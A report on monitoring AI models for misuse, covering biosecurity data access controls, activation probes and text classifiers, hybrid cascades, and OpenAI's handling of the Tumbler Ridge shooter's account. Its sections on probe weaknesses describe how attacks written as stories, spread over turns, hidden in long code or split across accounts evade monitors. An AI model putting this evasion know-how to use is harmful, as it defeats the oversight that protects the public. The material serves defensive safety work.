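In *A message to our participants*, UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins, said the data had come from researchers at three academic institutions. It contained no names or addresses, and Alibaba removed the listings, reportedly before any sales. UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) confirms that someone had taken the data off the cloud platform in breach of the researchers' agreement. The first warning seems to have come from outside, since UK Biobank learned of the leak from an email, according to a headline from Caixin, which later published *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026).

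After a breach by a few people, UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone, limited the size of files that researchers could export, and promised to check exports daily. It is also developing software to stop participants' records from leaving while letting research results through. The closure lasted about half a year and interrupted the work of thousands of scientists. In late October UK Biobank was still waiting for official approval to reopen in phases, and the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a briefing on the staged reopening for December 16.

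Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes from the incident that checking researchers before they get access is not enough. Logs and secure environments must also be backed by institutions that are accountable for what happens to the data afterwards.

Registration, access logs and secure research environments are in everyday use, mostly to protect patients' privacy. Some pathogen databases also have basic controls. GISAID, which holds influenza and other virus sequences, requires users to provide an institutional email address and agree to its terms. The Biosecurity Data Levels, the Pathogen Data Board and the full NTI framework are still proposals. None of these proposals cites a case in which a repository's monitoring caught someone misusing AI. The UK Biobank incident was a leak of health data with no reported connection to AI misuse.

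### An example of a bulk download

Suppose a repository holds 40,000 records at BDL-2 and has 2,000 registered users, who typically download about 50 records on a working day. One night, an account opened eight days earlier downloads 12,000. Its owner registered with a university email address and said they were studying how a virus spreads among poultry. The connection comes from a country where the university has no campus.

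The repository can see the account's name, affiliation and stated purpose, the internet address, the time and the exact records. It can check whether those records fit the purpose and ask the university whether the person works there. But it can't tell whether the owner or a thief was using the account, whether the records will train an AI model, or whether that model would help design a vaccine or a weapon. An honest student who wanted a complete dataset and was travelling would leave the same trace.

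False alarms are easier to handle at a data repository than on a chatbot service. If 1% of users make an unusual but honest bulk download each month, and a real thief appears once in five years, the repository investigates 1,200 honest users for each thief. Precision is below 0.1%, but there are only 20 checks a month, so an employee could telephone every flagged user. A download limit would give the repository more time to catch a thief. At 500 records a day, the account would need 24 days to collect what it took in one night, though honest users who needed the full dataset would have to request an exemption.

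A model provider might have other evidence. Suppose that, in the same week, someone at the same university asks a coding agent to fine-tune a genomic model on virus data. Suppose also that one user in 100,000 is malicious, and that a malicious user is 100 times more likely than a harmless one to make the download and 20 times more likely to make the request. Together, the download and the request would raise the chance of misuse to about 2%. The true figure would be lower, because the two may not come from the same person, and an honest vaccine researcher who does one is quite likely to do the other. A chance that low might justify a call to the university, but it would hardly justify a ban.

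Someone would also have to connect the two records. The repository and the provider could ask each other about suspicious accounts. Either approach would need a legal basis for sharing personal data and a reliable way to match accounts. A government body could receive alerts from both, but some scientists would be reluctant to let the state track their research interests. One person told Carter and Butchello that scientists might withhold identifying information for fear of funding cuts or intimidation.

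Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that institutions train a shared detection model without pooling their raw data, but this would link holders of biological data with one another, not with AI companies. Pannu describes a similar gap among companies that make DNA to order, which have no system for comparing orders in real time and no agreement on who would run one.

### Public data and other countries' rules

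Much of the relevant data is already public, including the smallpox genome. Pannu accepts that it would be impossible to remove this data from the internet, so the proposal covers only new data. She expects governments and foundations to spend heavily on datasets for biological AI, and argues for deciding who can use the most dangerous parts before anyone publishes them. On this view, the controls would do little at first and more as new data outgrew the old. They would achieve less if models could learn the same things from data that is already public.

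Pannu also argues that even minor barriers help, because much of the data is currently open to anonymous users. She is mainly concerned about small groups and lone actors, since a government would struggle to protect its own population from a pandemic it had started. That may be true of most governments, but the Soviet Union ran a large biological weapons programme anyway. A state laboratory can also make its own measurements instead of downloading data, and monitoring repository downloads would not detect this.

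A country could also undermine the controls by publishing an equivalent of a dataset that another country restricts, because people will use the open version. Existing rules on biological data are often national and aimed at privacy, such as the guidance on human genomic data that Britain's Department of Health and Social Care published in *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They think this is achievable because no country benefits from a pandemic, and Pannu names China and the United States as having a shared interest. *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity*, an interview with Pannu and Bloomfield, adds that most of the data in the highest levels comes from the United States, so American rules alone could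 cover much of it for now.

### The open-science objection

Open data lets scientists check one another's results, build on them and work without the backing of a rich institution. Access controls slow this work. NIH committees that approve requests for human genetic data can take months, and applicants have complained of arbitrary decisions that are hard to appeal. Checks on legitimacy also tend to favour established universities over new or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. After the UK Biobank leak, a scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that treating every researcher as a risk "would throttle the science the resource enables".

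Proponents reply that nearly all data would stay open. Pannu estimates about 99%, but says this is a guess because nobody tracks these datasets comprehensively. She thinks the highest levels would affect perhaps a few dozen laboratories, many of which probably limit access already. The proposal includes deadlines and appeals to avoid the NIH's problems. A shared research environment might even help scientists by bringing scattered datasets together with the computing power to analyse them, but this depends on funding, and such environments have little record of supporting large AI training runs. Carter and Butchello point out that a hosted tool can reach more people than a downloadable one, because users need less expertise and no powerful computer of their own.

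These replies are hardest to defend in an outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), another University of Virginia blog post, argues that much of the early research on the virus might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4, including studies of how it enters human cells and escapes antibodies. Scientists shared the first genome openly on January 10, 2020, and vaccine developers were using the new data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

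Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the COVID-19 outbreak would become, and a panel that waited for certainty could have delayed the vaccines. The blog post therefore calls for a quick exception that doesn't depend on a committee's deliberations. One option would be to lift restrictions automatically once health authorities confirm that a new virus is spreading between people. Vaccine developers would get the data immediately, but so would everyone else, and nobody could restrict it again after the outbreak.

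## Comparing outside monitoring with reading the model's internals

A data repository cannot track its files after someone downloads them, but a company that runs a model can monitor the model while it runs by training a probe on its activations. Google DeepMind has added probes to Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI and Anthropic also use probes.

### How a linear probe works

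A language model splits text into tokens (word fragments) and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token. In Beam, a model from the company Reflection AI, the list has 5,120 numbers. A linear probe takes the list from one layer, multiplies each number by a learned weight, and adds up the results along with a constant:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

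Here the x values are the activations, the w values are the weights and b is the constant. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the probe flags the token.

Suppose a layer had only three activations per token, the weights were 0.8, −0.5 and 1.2, b was −1.5 and the threshold was 1. A token with activations of 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5 would score 1.6 + 0.5 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.2, so the probe would flag it. A token with activations of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.0 would score 0.4 − 0.5 + 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.4, so the probe would not flag it.

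To find the weights, a developer runs labelled examples of harmful and harmless text through the model, saves the activations, and adjusts the weights until the scores separate the two groups as well as possible. This does not change the model itself. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the basic version as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on one layer's activations.

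A request has many tokens, so the probe also needs a rule for combining their scores. The average for the two tokens above is 0.4, so a probe that averaged them would miss the suspicious one. Many newer probes are small neural networks with more elaborate rules. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe one they built for Beam. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens, so the same words can score differently depending on what came before.

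### Predicting harm without explaining it

A probe only has to predict a label, such as "harmful", from a model's activations. If it is accurate, that shows the prediction is possible, but not that the model uses those activations to produce its replies. Mechanistic interpretability has the more ambitious aim of explaining how the model's computation produces those replies. For example, if a researcher changes certain activations and the model stops refusing a request, that is evidence that those activations contribute to the refusal.

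A probe may rely on a superficial feature that happens to accompany harm in its training data. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) had to guard against this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, where GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The first examples relied too much on particular words, so the team changed how it generated them and used a simple word-counting classifier to find and remove examples that still relied too much on such words.

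An accurate prediction is enough to block a request. Explanation matters more when someone has to review the decision. A reviewer can't tell from a high score what the user was trying to do, so they still have to read the text.

### Why probes need little computing

The model already computes its activations to produce a reply, so a probe that reads them adds only its own arithmetic. Anthropic's paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a linear probe reading every layer of the model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. Running the much smaller Gemma 3 4B as a separate text classifier would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

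On a live service, the overhead is higher than the arithmetic suggests, because the system has to hold back each token until its score arrives. Alfano and colleagues measured this with Beam running on four chips and serving 64 users at once. When the probe shared one of those chips, total output fell by 4.8%, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe its own chip reduced the loss to 0.6%. But the extra chip increased the hardware by 25%, so output per chip fell by about 20%, and sharing was more efficient.

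Training data is the other main expense. Alfano and colleagues used a language model to label more than a million passages, often asking it several questions about each. A provider pays for this labelling once per probe, but pays to run a text classifier on every exchange, so the probe soon becomes cheaper for a service with millions of users. A company with a few hundred users might spend less by having a general model check its traffic.

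An intermediate option is to retrain only the model's final layer as a classifier. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that this outperformed separate classifiers a quarter of the main model's size. Linear probes did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size.

### How accurate probes are

Early probes were nearly as good as text classifiers at ranking cases but weaker at the low false positive rates a provider needs. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. At a 1% false positive rate, their best probe found 43% of these conversations and the best text model found 55%, but the probe used about a millionth of the computation. A high-stakes conversation may not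 involve misuse, as when a patient asks about a dangerous symptom, so these figures are better evidence about the method than about how much misuse it would catch.

Google DeepMind's work is closer to the problem. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. They compared these with the same model instructed to read each request and classify it. The probe they selected for further tests had a weighted error of 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for the text classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The margins of error were wide, so the difference may be due to chance. The weighting also counts a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as heavily as a missed attack, so a low overall error can hide a high rate of misses:

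| Test on Gemini | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Short attack requests missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks developed over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Ordinary coding requests flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |

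The probe was better at detecting known jailbreaks and raised fewer false alarms on security questions. It was much worse when the harmful purpose emerged gradually or another model had disguised it in a story. Neither method was good enough to use alone, since even the 0.3% false-alarm rate would flag 30,000 of every 10 million ordinary requests.

A text classifier trained for the task is harder for a probe to outperform than a general model given instructions. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared probes with trained text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to extract information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set every classifier to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. A linear probe that read all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed, which was better than a small text classifier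 and almost as good as one three times larger, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

The newest comparison favours probes more strongly. Alfano and colleagues, who work for Beam's developer, tested their probe on 6,282 records of agents at work, which a language model had divided into passages and labelled separately. Three general models read the same passages with the preceding text. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless records in a separate sample. These are the results for the probe and for Kimi K3, the text model that caught the most harmful passages at this setting:

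| Result | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful passages caught | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless passages flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% |
| Records containing harm flagged | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmless records flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| Single harmful requests caught | 78.7% | 75.5% |
| Single harmless requests flagged | 5.7% | 2.9% |

In the first row, the probe is much better at finding where the harm occurs, but the two methods are almost equal at detecting whether a record contains any harm. At this setting, a provider that reviews accounts the next day would therefore gain little from the probe. The probe would be more useful for stopping an agent in the middle of an attack, though its first flag came after the first harmful passage in 28% of the harmful records, and it never flagged another 6%.

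The probe's advantage on whole records was larger with a stricter threshold. When the researchers aimed to flag only 1% of harmless records, the probe caught 80% of the harmful ones, compared with 73% for the best text model.

On single requests, however, the text models did better at low false positive rates. They also raised fewer false alarms on 3,217 harmless coding sessions, although they judged each session as a whole rather than scoring it continuously. The probe flagged about 18 of these sessions (0.56%), and Kimi K3 flagged one.

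The comparison favours the probe, which was trained on a million passages labelled under the same policy as the test, while the text models had only a written prompt and one call per passage. The researchers also excluded passages that the labelling model could not clearly classify, and these may be the hardest for any monitor. The results are good evidence that a specialised probe can beat a general text model, but they do not show that it would beat a text classifier trained on the same million passages.

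### Long inputs

A simple probe can fail almost completely on a long prompt. Kramár and colleagues hid harmful requests among computer code and compared these prompts with harmless ones that were more than 900,000 tokens long on average. If 50 tokens scored 4 each and 900,000 others scored −1, a probe that averaged the scores would give the prompt about −0.9997, barely above the −1 it would give without the attack.

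Using the highest score solves this problem but creates another. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold by accident, a prompt of 900,000 tokens would have about a 59% chance of triggering a false alarm. The Gemini probe averages over small groups of ten neighbouring tokens and then takes the highest average, so a single odd token has less effect and a harmful sentence still stands out:

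| How the monitor combines tokens | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Probe, highest-scoring tokens | 0% | 44.0% |
| Probe, highest average of ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Training a probe on long prompts also works, but it increased the training cost 22-fold. Text classifiers can miss long attacks too. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model, missed 55% of them.

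### New subjects and settings

A probe has to learn a new policy from examples, while a general text model can apply one as soon as someone changes its instructions. The probe for Beam covers only cyber misuse, and Alfano and colleagues say that extending it to biological weapons would require new data, a clear policy and separate tests.

Accuracy can also fall when the subject stays the same but the requests come from a different source. At the same threshold, the Beam probe flagged 2.5% of harmless records from the team's own simulations and 6.9% of those from real deployments. A little data from the new setting can help considerably. McKenzie and colleagues improved their probes with as few as 32 examples.

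*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives an extreme example of a threshold that did not work as intended on test data. The probe was designed to predict whether an agent would obey a hostile instruction hidden in its data. It had an AUC of 0.92, but at a threshold intended to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. Thresholds intended to allow 10% false alarms produced between 18.7% and 20% on the test. With only 38 positive cases, this is weak evidence about probes in general, but the result shows why a provider should test the exact threshold it plans to use.

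### New versions of the model

A probe's weights fit the activations of one model. When a developer trains that model further, the same text produces different activations, and the old weights may no longer fit them. A text classifier avoids this problem because the same text gives it the same input, whichever model wrote it.

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes for four tasks on two small open-weight models, then updated the models in 12 ways without changing the probes. Storing the parameters with less numerical precision, which makes a model cheaper to run, lowered the probes' AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of tests. Fine-tuning lowered it that much in 43% to 54% of tests, depending on the method.

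The damage also depended on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of tests, probes for harmful requests in 36%, and probes that separated unsafe requests from similarly worded safe ones in only 8%.

In most cases, the information was still in the activations but had moved. Duan fixed all 111 failures chosen for repair by realigning the new activations with the old ones, without any new labels. This is encouraging for routine updates, though both models were far smaller than those that frontier companies run. An entirely new model normally needs a new probe. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) explores a way to avoid this by describing each activation by its relation to a set of anchor examples instead of using the raw numbers.

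### Passing doubtful cases to a text classifier

Even a good probe raises too many false alarms to block users by itself. If one coding session in 1,000 involved misuse, a probe with 94% recall and the 0.56% false positive rate measured on coding sessions would raise about six false alarms for each real case. A hybrid system is therefore a cascade, in which a text classifier checks what the probe flags.

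Anthropic's version, described by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, has three steps:

1. A linear probe scores the exchange continuously as the reply grows.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. This happens for about 5.5% of traffic.
3. The system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the text classifier, and uses the result to decide whether to block the reply.

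Suppose the probe gives a harmless exchange a score of 2, the text classifier gives it −1.5, and the system blocks anything above 1. The combined score is 1.1 − 0.675, or about 0.4, so the user gets the reply. With the probe alone, the system would have wrongly blocked it.

Google DeepMind's design, by contrast, uses the probe's result when its score is very high or very low and refers only the cases in between to a second monitor. Referring about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, although the margins of error overlapped.

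Hybrid monitors work best when their parts make different mistakes. Anthropic found that a probe and a text classifier agreed less closely on jailbreak attempts than two text classifiers did, and that combining them stopped more attacks than either did alone. McKenzie and colleagues found a similar benefit even when the text model was less accurate than the probe.

Anthropic tested its hybrid on live traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anyone. It would have refused 0.05% of requests, far fewer than the company's early 2025 classifiers did. An earlier cascade made only of text classifiers refused 0.036%, so the reduction can't be attributed to the probe. The probe instead saved computation, with the hybrid needing about an eighth as much as that cascade.

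The evidence that the hybrid also stops more attacks is weaker. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on it over more than 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. They had made 569,000 attempts on the earlier cascade and found five. At that rate, they would have expected to find between one and two in the hybrid, so the difference could easily be chance.

Attackers may also adapt to whatever defence a provider uses. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Beam, the share that succeeded without being flagged fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacking program had received no feedback from the probe, so it could not adjust to it. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt.

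### Split tasks still look harmless inside the model

Probes are less suited to detecting a harmful task that has been decomposed into smaller requests than one that has been disguised. A jailbreak usually still contains a harmful request, which the model has to interpret to answer. Each part of a decomposed task may be an ordinary question, so there may be nothing harmful for the model to represent.

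Brown and colleagues plotted Llama-3-8B's activations on a two-dimensional map that places texts with similar activations close together. Jailbreaks landed near the dangerous questions that models refuse, while decomposed requests, which split a task into parts, landed mostly near the harmless questions that models answer. The more parts a task had, the more harmless those parts looked.

The map suggests, but does not prove, that decomposition hides harm from a probe as well as from a reader. Reducing thousands of numbers to two discards most of the information, so a probe might find a difference that the map does not show. Brown and colleagues did not report training a probe on these activations. Fine-tuning improved their text classifier, so the requests contained some usable signal. Llama-3-8B is also a small model, and a more capable one might represent the requests differently.

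### Why activations add no information about the user

A model computes its activations from the text it reads, so two people who send it identical conversations produce identical activations. Even an improved probe is therefore no better than a text classifier at identifying which of them intends harm.

Gao states this formally. Let O be everything the model has read, A the activations and Y the fact that the monitor wants to know, such as whether the user intends harm. Then:

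I(Y; A | O) = 0

This means that A provides no information about Y beyond what O already provides. In principle, a text classifier with unlimited computing power could calculate the activations from the text. Real text classifiers have limited computing power, so a probe can still outperform one. The main model has already done a lot of computation to interpret the text, and the probe uses the results.

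The result holds only if O includes everything that went into the activations. If a text classifier sees just the latest request while the model has read the whole conversation, the probe has extra information. But the provider could give the classifier the whole conversation too.

### The proof that activations cannot reveal who combines the answers

Sun and colleagues prove a related limit for their case of three accounts that each ask for one piece of a harmful task. The accounts belong to strangers in one situation and to a single attacker in the other, and the proof follows the requests in order:

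1. The first request is the same in both situations, so the model computes the same activations and a probe gives the same score.
2. The monitor therefore has the same information in both, and makes the same decision.
3. The next request arrives with the same history behind it, so the activations, score and decision are again the same. This continues until the last request.

If the model or the monitor makes random choices, the proof uses the same random draws in both situations. Every decision then matches, yet only the attacker ends up with the complete answer. No probe, however accurate, can tell the two situations apart, because it receives the same input in both.

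The argument covers anything the service computes from its own records, including draft replies, summaries, extra samples from the model and changes to the model's parameters. It depends on several assumptions:

- The service's records are the same in both situations, including the accounts, timing and network data. A careless attacker who reuses a payment card breaks this assumption.
- No single account obtains all the pieces. Otherwise the provider could detect the task by following that account.
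- The model and monitor have no outside information about who combines the answers.
- The monitor sometimes lets all the pieces through. If it blocked everything, the attack would fail, but the monitor still wouldn't know which situation it was in.

The proof doesn't rule out probes being useful. A probe may be better than a text classifier at recognising what each request asks for, and may spot a piece that few harmless users need. If attackers tend to phrase their requests differently from other users, a probe might detect that too. But to learn who combines the answers, the provider needs evidence from outside the requests, such as a reliable identity check or a log of what happened when someone ran the code.

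### Choosing between the sources of evidence

Only whoever runs a model can install a probe in it. A business that uses a model through its developer's API receives only text, so it has to rely on a text classifier or on the developer's own probes. A company that hosts an open-weight model can install a probe itself. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes an open-source library that connects probes to common software for running models and can stop a reply before the model generates the next token. Someone who runs an open-weight model in order to misuse it has no reason to install a probe.

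Like a text classifier, a probe can score an exchange without storing it, so it works under zero data retention. But its developers need text to train it. Google DeepMind used samples of user traffic with personal details removed, and more than half of the training records for the Beam probe came from deployments.

The four sources of evidence compare as follows:

| | Probe | Text classifier | Account history | Deployment signals |
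|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can use it** | Whoever runs the model | Anyone with access to the exchanges | The provider, or a business that can tell its users apart | The business running the application, cloud hosts, platforms and victims |
| **Cost** | Very little computing, but training for each model and policy | Computing for every exchange it reads, sometimes as much as the main model uses | Storage, repeated checks and human review | Logging, and staff to respond to alerts |
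| **What it detects** | Harmful content, including partway through a reply | Harmful content, under a policy that is easy to change | Repeated attempts, and tasks split within one account | Harmful actions and their effects, such as data theft or fake profiles |
| **What it misses** | The user's purpose, and who combines the answers | The same, along with some disguised content | Tasks split across accounts that nobody has linked | Preparation that has no visible effect yet, and offenders who control their own logs |
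| **Effect on privacy** | Analyses every exchange but need not store the text | Analyses the text of every exchange it checks, and reviewers may read what it flags | Links one person's requests over weeks or months | Can expose customers' files and other people's messages |

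## Deciding when to ban a user or call the police

A provider has to decide what to do when a monitor flags someone, whichever kind of evidence it uses. Most flags on a popular service are wrong, which is a reason to start with responses that are easy to undo. But a mild response may leave a dangerous person free to continue.

### The possible responses

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company deals with possible violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation. A trained reviewer reads it in context, including the user's earlier behaviour, and then dismisses the flag, bans the user or escalates the case. Investigators assess escalated cases using structured criteria, and consult mental health and behavioural experts about difficult ones. If they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police.

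Providers also have other options. A reasonable standard of evidence for each would be:

| Response | Evidence it should require | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic block | A classifier score above the threshold | A harmless user loses one answer |
| Human review | A flag for serious harm, or repeated blocks | A stranger reads a private conversation |
| Warning | A probable breach of the rules, confirmed by a second check | An honest user feels accused, or an attacker learns that someone has noticed |
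| Restriction | Repeated signs of misuse, or one serious sign with an unclear purpose | A researcher loses a capability they need |
| Ban | A clear and serious breach, which a person has confirmed in context | A harmless user loses their account and the work stored in it |
| Notice to a parent, chosen contact or likely victim | Signs that a particular person is in danger and that the recipient can help | The recipient learns something private, and may be the cause of the danger |
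| Referral to police | A credible risk of serious harm, assessed by people with relevant expertise | Police may search, arrest or injure an innocent person |

A provider doesn't have to take these steps in order. If a user describes an attack planned for tomorrow, the provider should refer the case to the police immediately, while a ban may be enough for a spammer.

The rule for a classifier's threshold, F / (F + M), also applies here. F is the harm from a false alarm and M is the harm from a miss. Suppose that wrongly sending police to someone's home is 1,000 times as bad as wrongly blocking one reply, and that failing to stop an attack is 10,000 times as bad. If either response were certain to prevent the attack, the provider should block at a probability of about 0.01% and call the police at about 9%. Ten of every eleven people referred to the police at that threshold would be harmless.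 In practice, neither response is certain to work, so both thresholds should be higher.

In October 2026, OpenAI announced more measures short of a ban. When recent chats contain warning signs of violence, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). It will also be able to end a conversation if the user keeps fixating on hurting another person. These measures need less evidence than a ban because the user keeps the account.

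A ban stops a user from getting more help through that account, but it also stops the provider from seeing what the user does next. This hardly matters with a spammer, but if a user may be planning to kill people, banning them without telling the police can mean that nobody is watching them.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to her former school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that around two dozen other people were injured.

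OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. According to a February 26 letter from the company's vice president of global policy to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026), an automated system detected the account in June 2025 and sent it for human review. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

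The shooter then used a second account. OpenAI had a system for detecting banned users who return, but it did not find this account until the shooter's name became public after the shooting. It then gave the details to the police.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had worked with outside experts "several months ago" to refine its criteria for referrals, and that the company would refer the June 2025 account if it were discovered today. If the new criteria were in force before the shooting, applying them to people OpenAI had already banned might have led to a referral in time. O'Leary mentions no such review. A provider that changes its criteria could recheck its most serious past cases if it still has the records.

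OpenAI has confirmed that it flagged, reviewed and banned the account without referring it to the police, and that there was a second account. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. One family alleges in a lawsuit that the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", but Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, reports that the company would not give the conversations to the provincial government. Without them, outsiders cannot judge how clear the warning was.

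### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of a critically wounded girl sued in March, alleging that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning a mass attack, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). Seven families filed suits in San Francisco in April. Thirty more people who had been at the school, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on September 2.

The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the conversations a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. The September complaints add that the company's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled them. One complaint alleges that Lehane or someone reporting to him made the decision and that Altman approved it. It makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes it but does not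 claim direct knowledge.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called the claim about Lehane "absolutely false" and denied that public relations played any part. He said the investigators and the legal department report to him. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether any investigator recommended contacting the police. If investigators did recommend it, the monitoring system detected the danger and the failure came afterwards. Otherwise, the problem was in the criteria or in how the reviewers applied them.

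In July the Government of British Columbia (2026) announced that it had retained lawyers to prepare its own case, citing OpenAI's failure to report threats made on its platform. In early September Premier David Eby accused the company of abandoning mediation, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026).

The province sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco on September 21. It wants damages for costs that include a replacement school and mental health care, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province also alleges that leaders overruled the safety team, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). The complaint relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Wall Street Journal* for this claim, so it is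 second-hand evidence. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports the province's allegation that OpenAI deactivated the account without permanently blocking its owner. OpenAI responded that it remained committed to working with governments and the police.

According to Lee's *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles. People generally have no legal duty to warn others about what a third person might do, but there are exceptions. In the 1976 *Tarasoff* case, California's Supreme Court ruled that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect someone their patient seriously threatens. A therapist has met the patient and can ask questions, while OpenAI's reviewers had only a record of what someone typed. A court would have to decide whether that record is enough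 to create a similar duty.

The lawsuits also give other providers a reason to "play dumb," an incentive Javadi and colleagues foresaw. OpenAI is vulnerable partly because its system flagged the account and its staff read the conversations. Holding providers liable for what a reasonable monitor would have noticed would avoid this problem, but courts would then need a standard for how good a monitor should be.

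### What OpenAI has changed

The most important change is to the criteria for referrals. Reviewers can now treat a risk as imminent and credible even if the user does not mention all of the target, means and timing of an attack. This is sensible, since someone planning an attack has no particular reason to tell a chatbot all three.

O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the automated systems' thresholds. O'Leary did not say in the letter how often OpenAI will make these checks or whether it will publish the results.

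OpenAI has also involved people close to the user more. It notifies parents when it bans a teenager's linked account for violence. It may also notify them if the system and trained reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. Parents cannot read the conversations, and the notice contains only what they need to help keep the teenager safe. In April OpenAI said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact to receive similar notices.

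A parent can talk to a teenager, remove a weapon or call a doctor, often before the police could act. But some teenagers are in distress because of their parents, and notifying the parents could make things worse. Adults can avoid this problem by choosing their own contact, though someone planning violence may not choose anyone.

OpenAI treats suicide risk differently from threats to others. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that in 2025 OpenAI did not automatically refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Instead, ChatGPT pointed people towards crisis services and professionals.

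Anthropic's known reports to the authorities come mainly from investigations of organised misuse. It informed governments about the virologists' relay and worked with authorities during the 2025 espionage campaign. In such cases a company can spend days collecting technical evidence, but a reviewer who reads one person's threats may have to decide within hours whether to report them, with little evidence beyond the conversation.

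### What the number of referrals shows

OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. According to MobileSyrup, Kwon said OpenAI has more than one billion users, which works out to about one referral for every five million users. OpenAI now refers people regularly, though still very rarely relative to its number of users, and these figures don't show whether it refers the right people.

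Two hypothetical services could publish the same number:

| | Service A | Service B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who pose a serious threat | 200 | 2,000 |
| Users referred to police | 200 | 200 |
| Referred users who pose a serious threat | 150 | 20 |
| Precision | 75% | 10% |
| Recall | 75% | 1% |

Service A finds most of the dangerous users and is usually right about the people it refers. Service B misses 99% of the dangerous users, and nine in ten of the people it refers are harmless.

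Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company did not give the countries involved, the number of arrests or charges, or a figure for any earlier quarter. If the next figure is 300, the increase could be due to more violence, more users, better detection or a lower threshold for referral.

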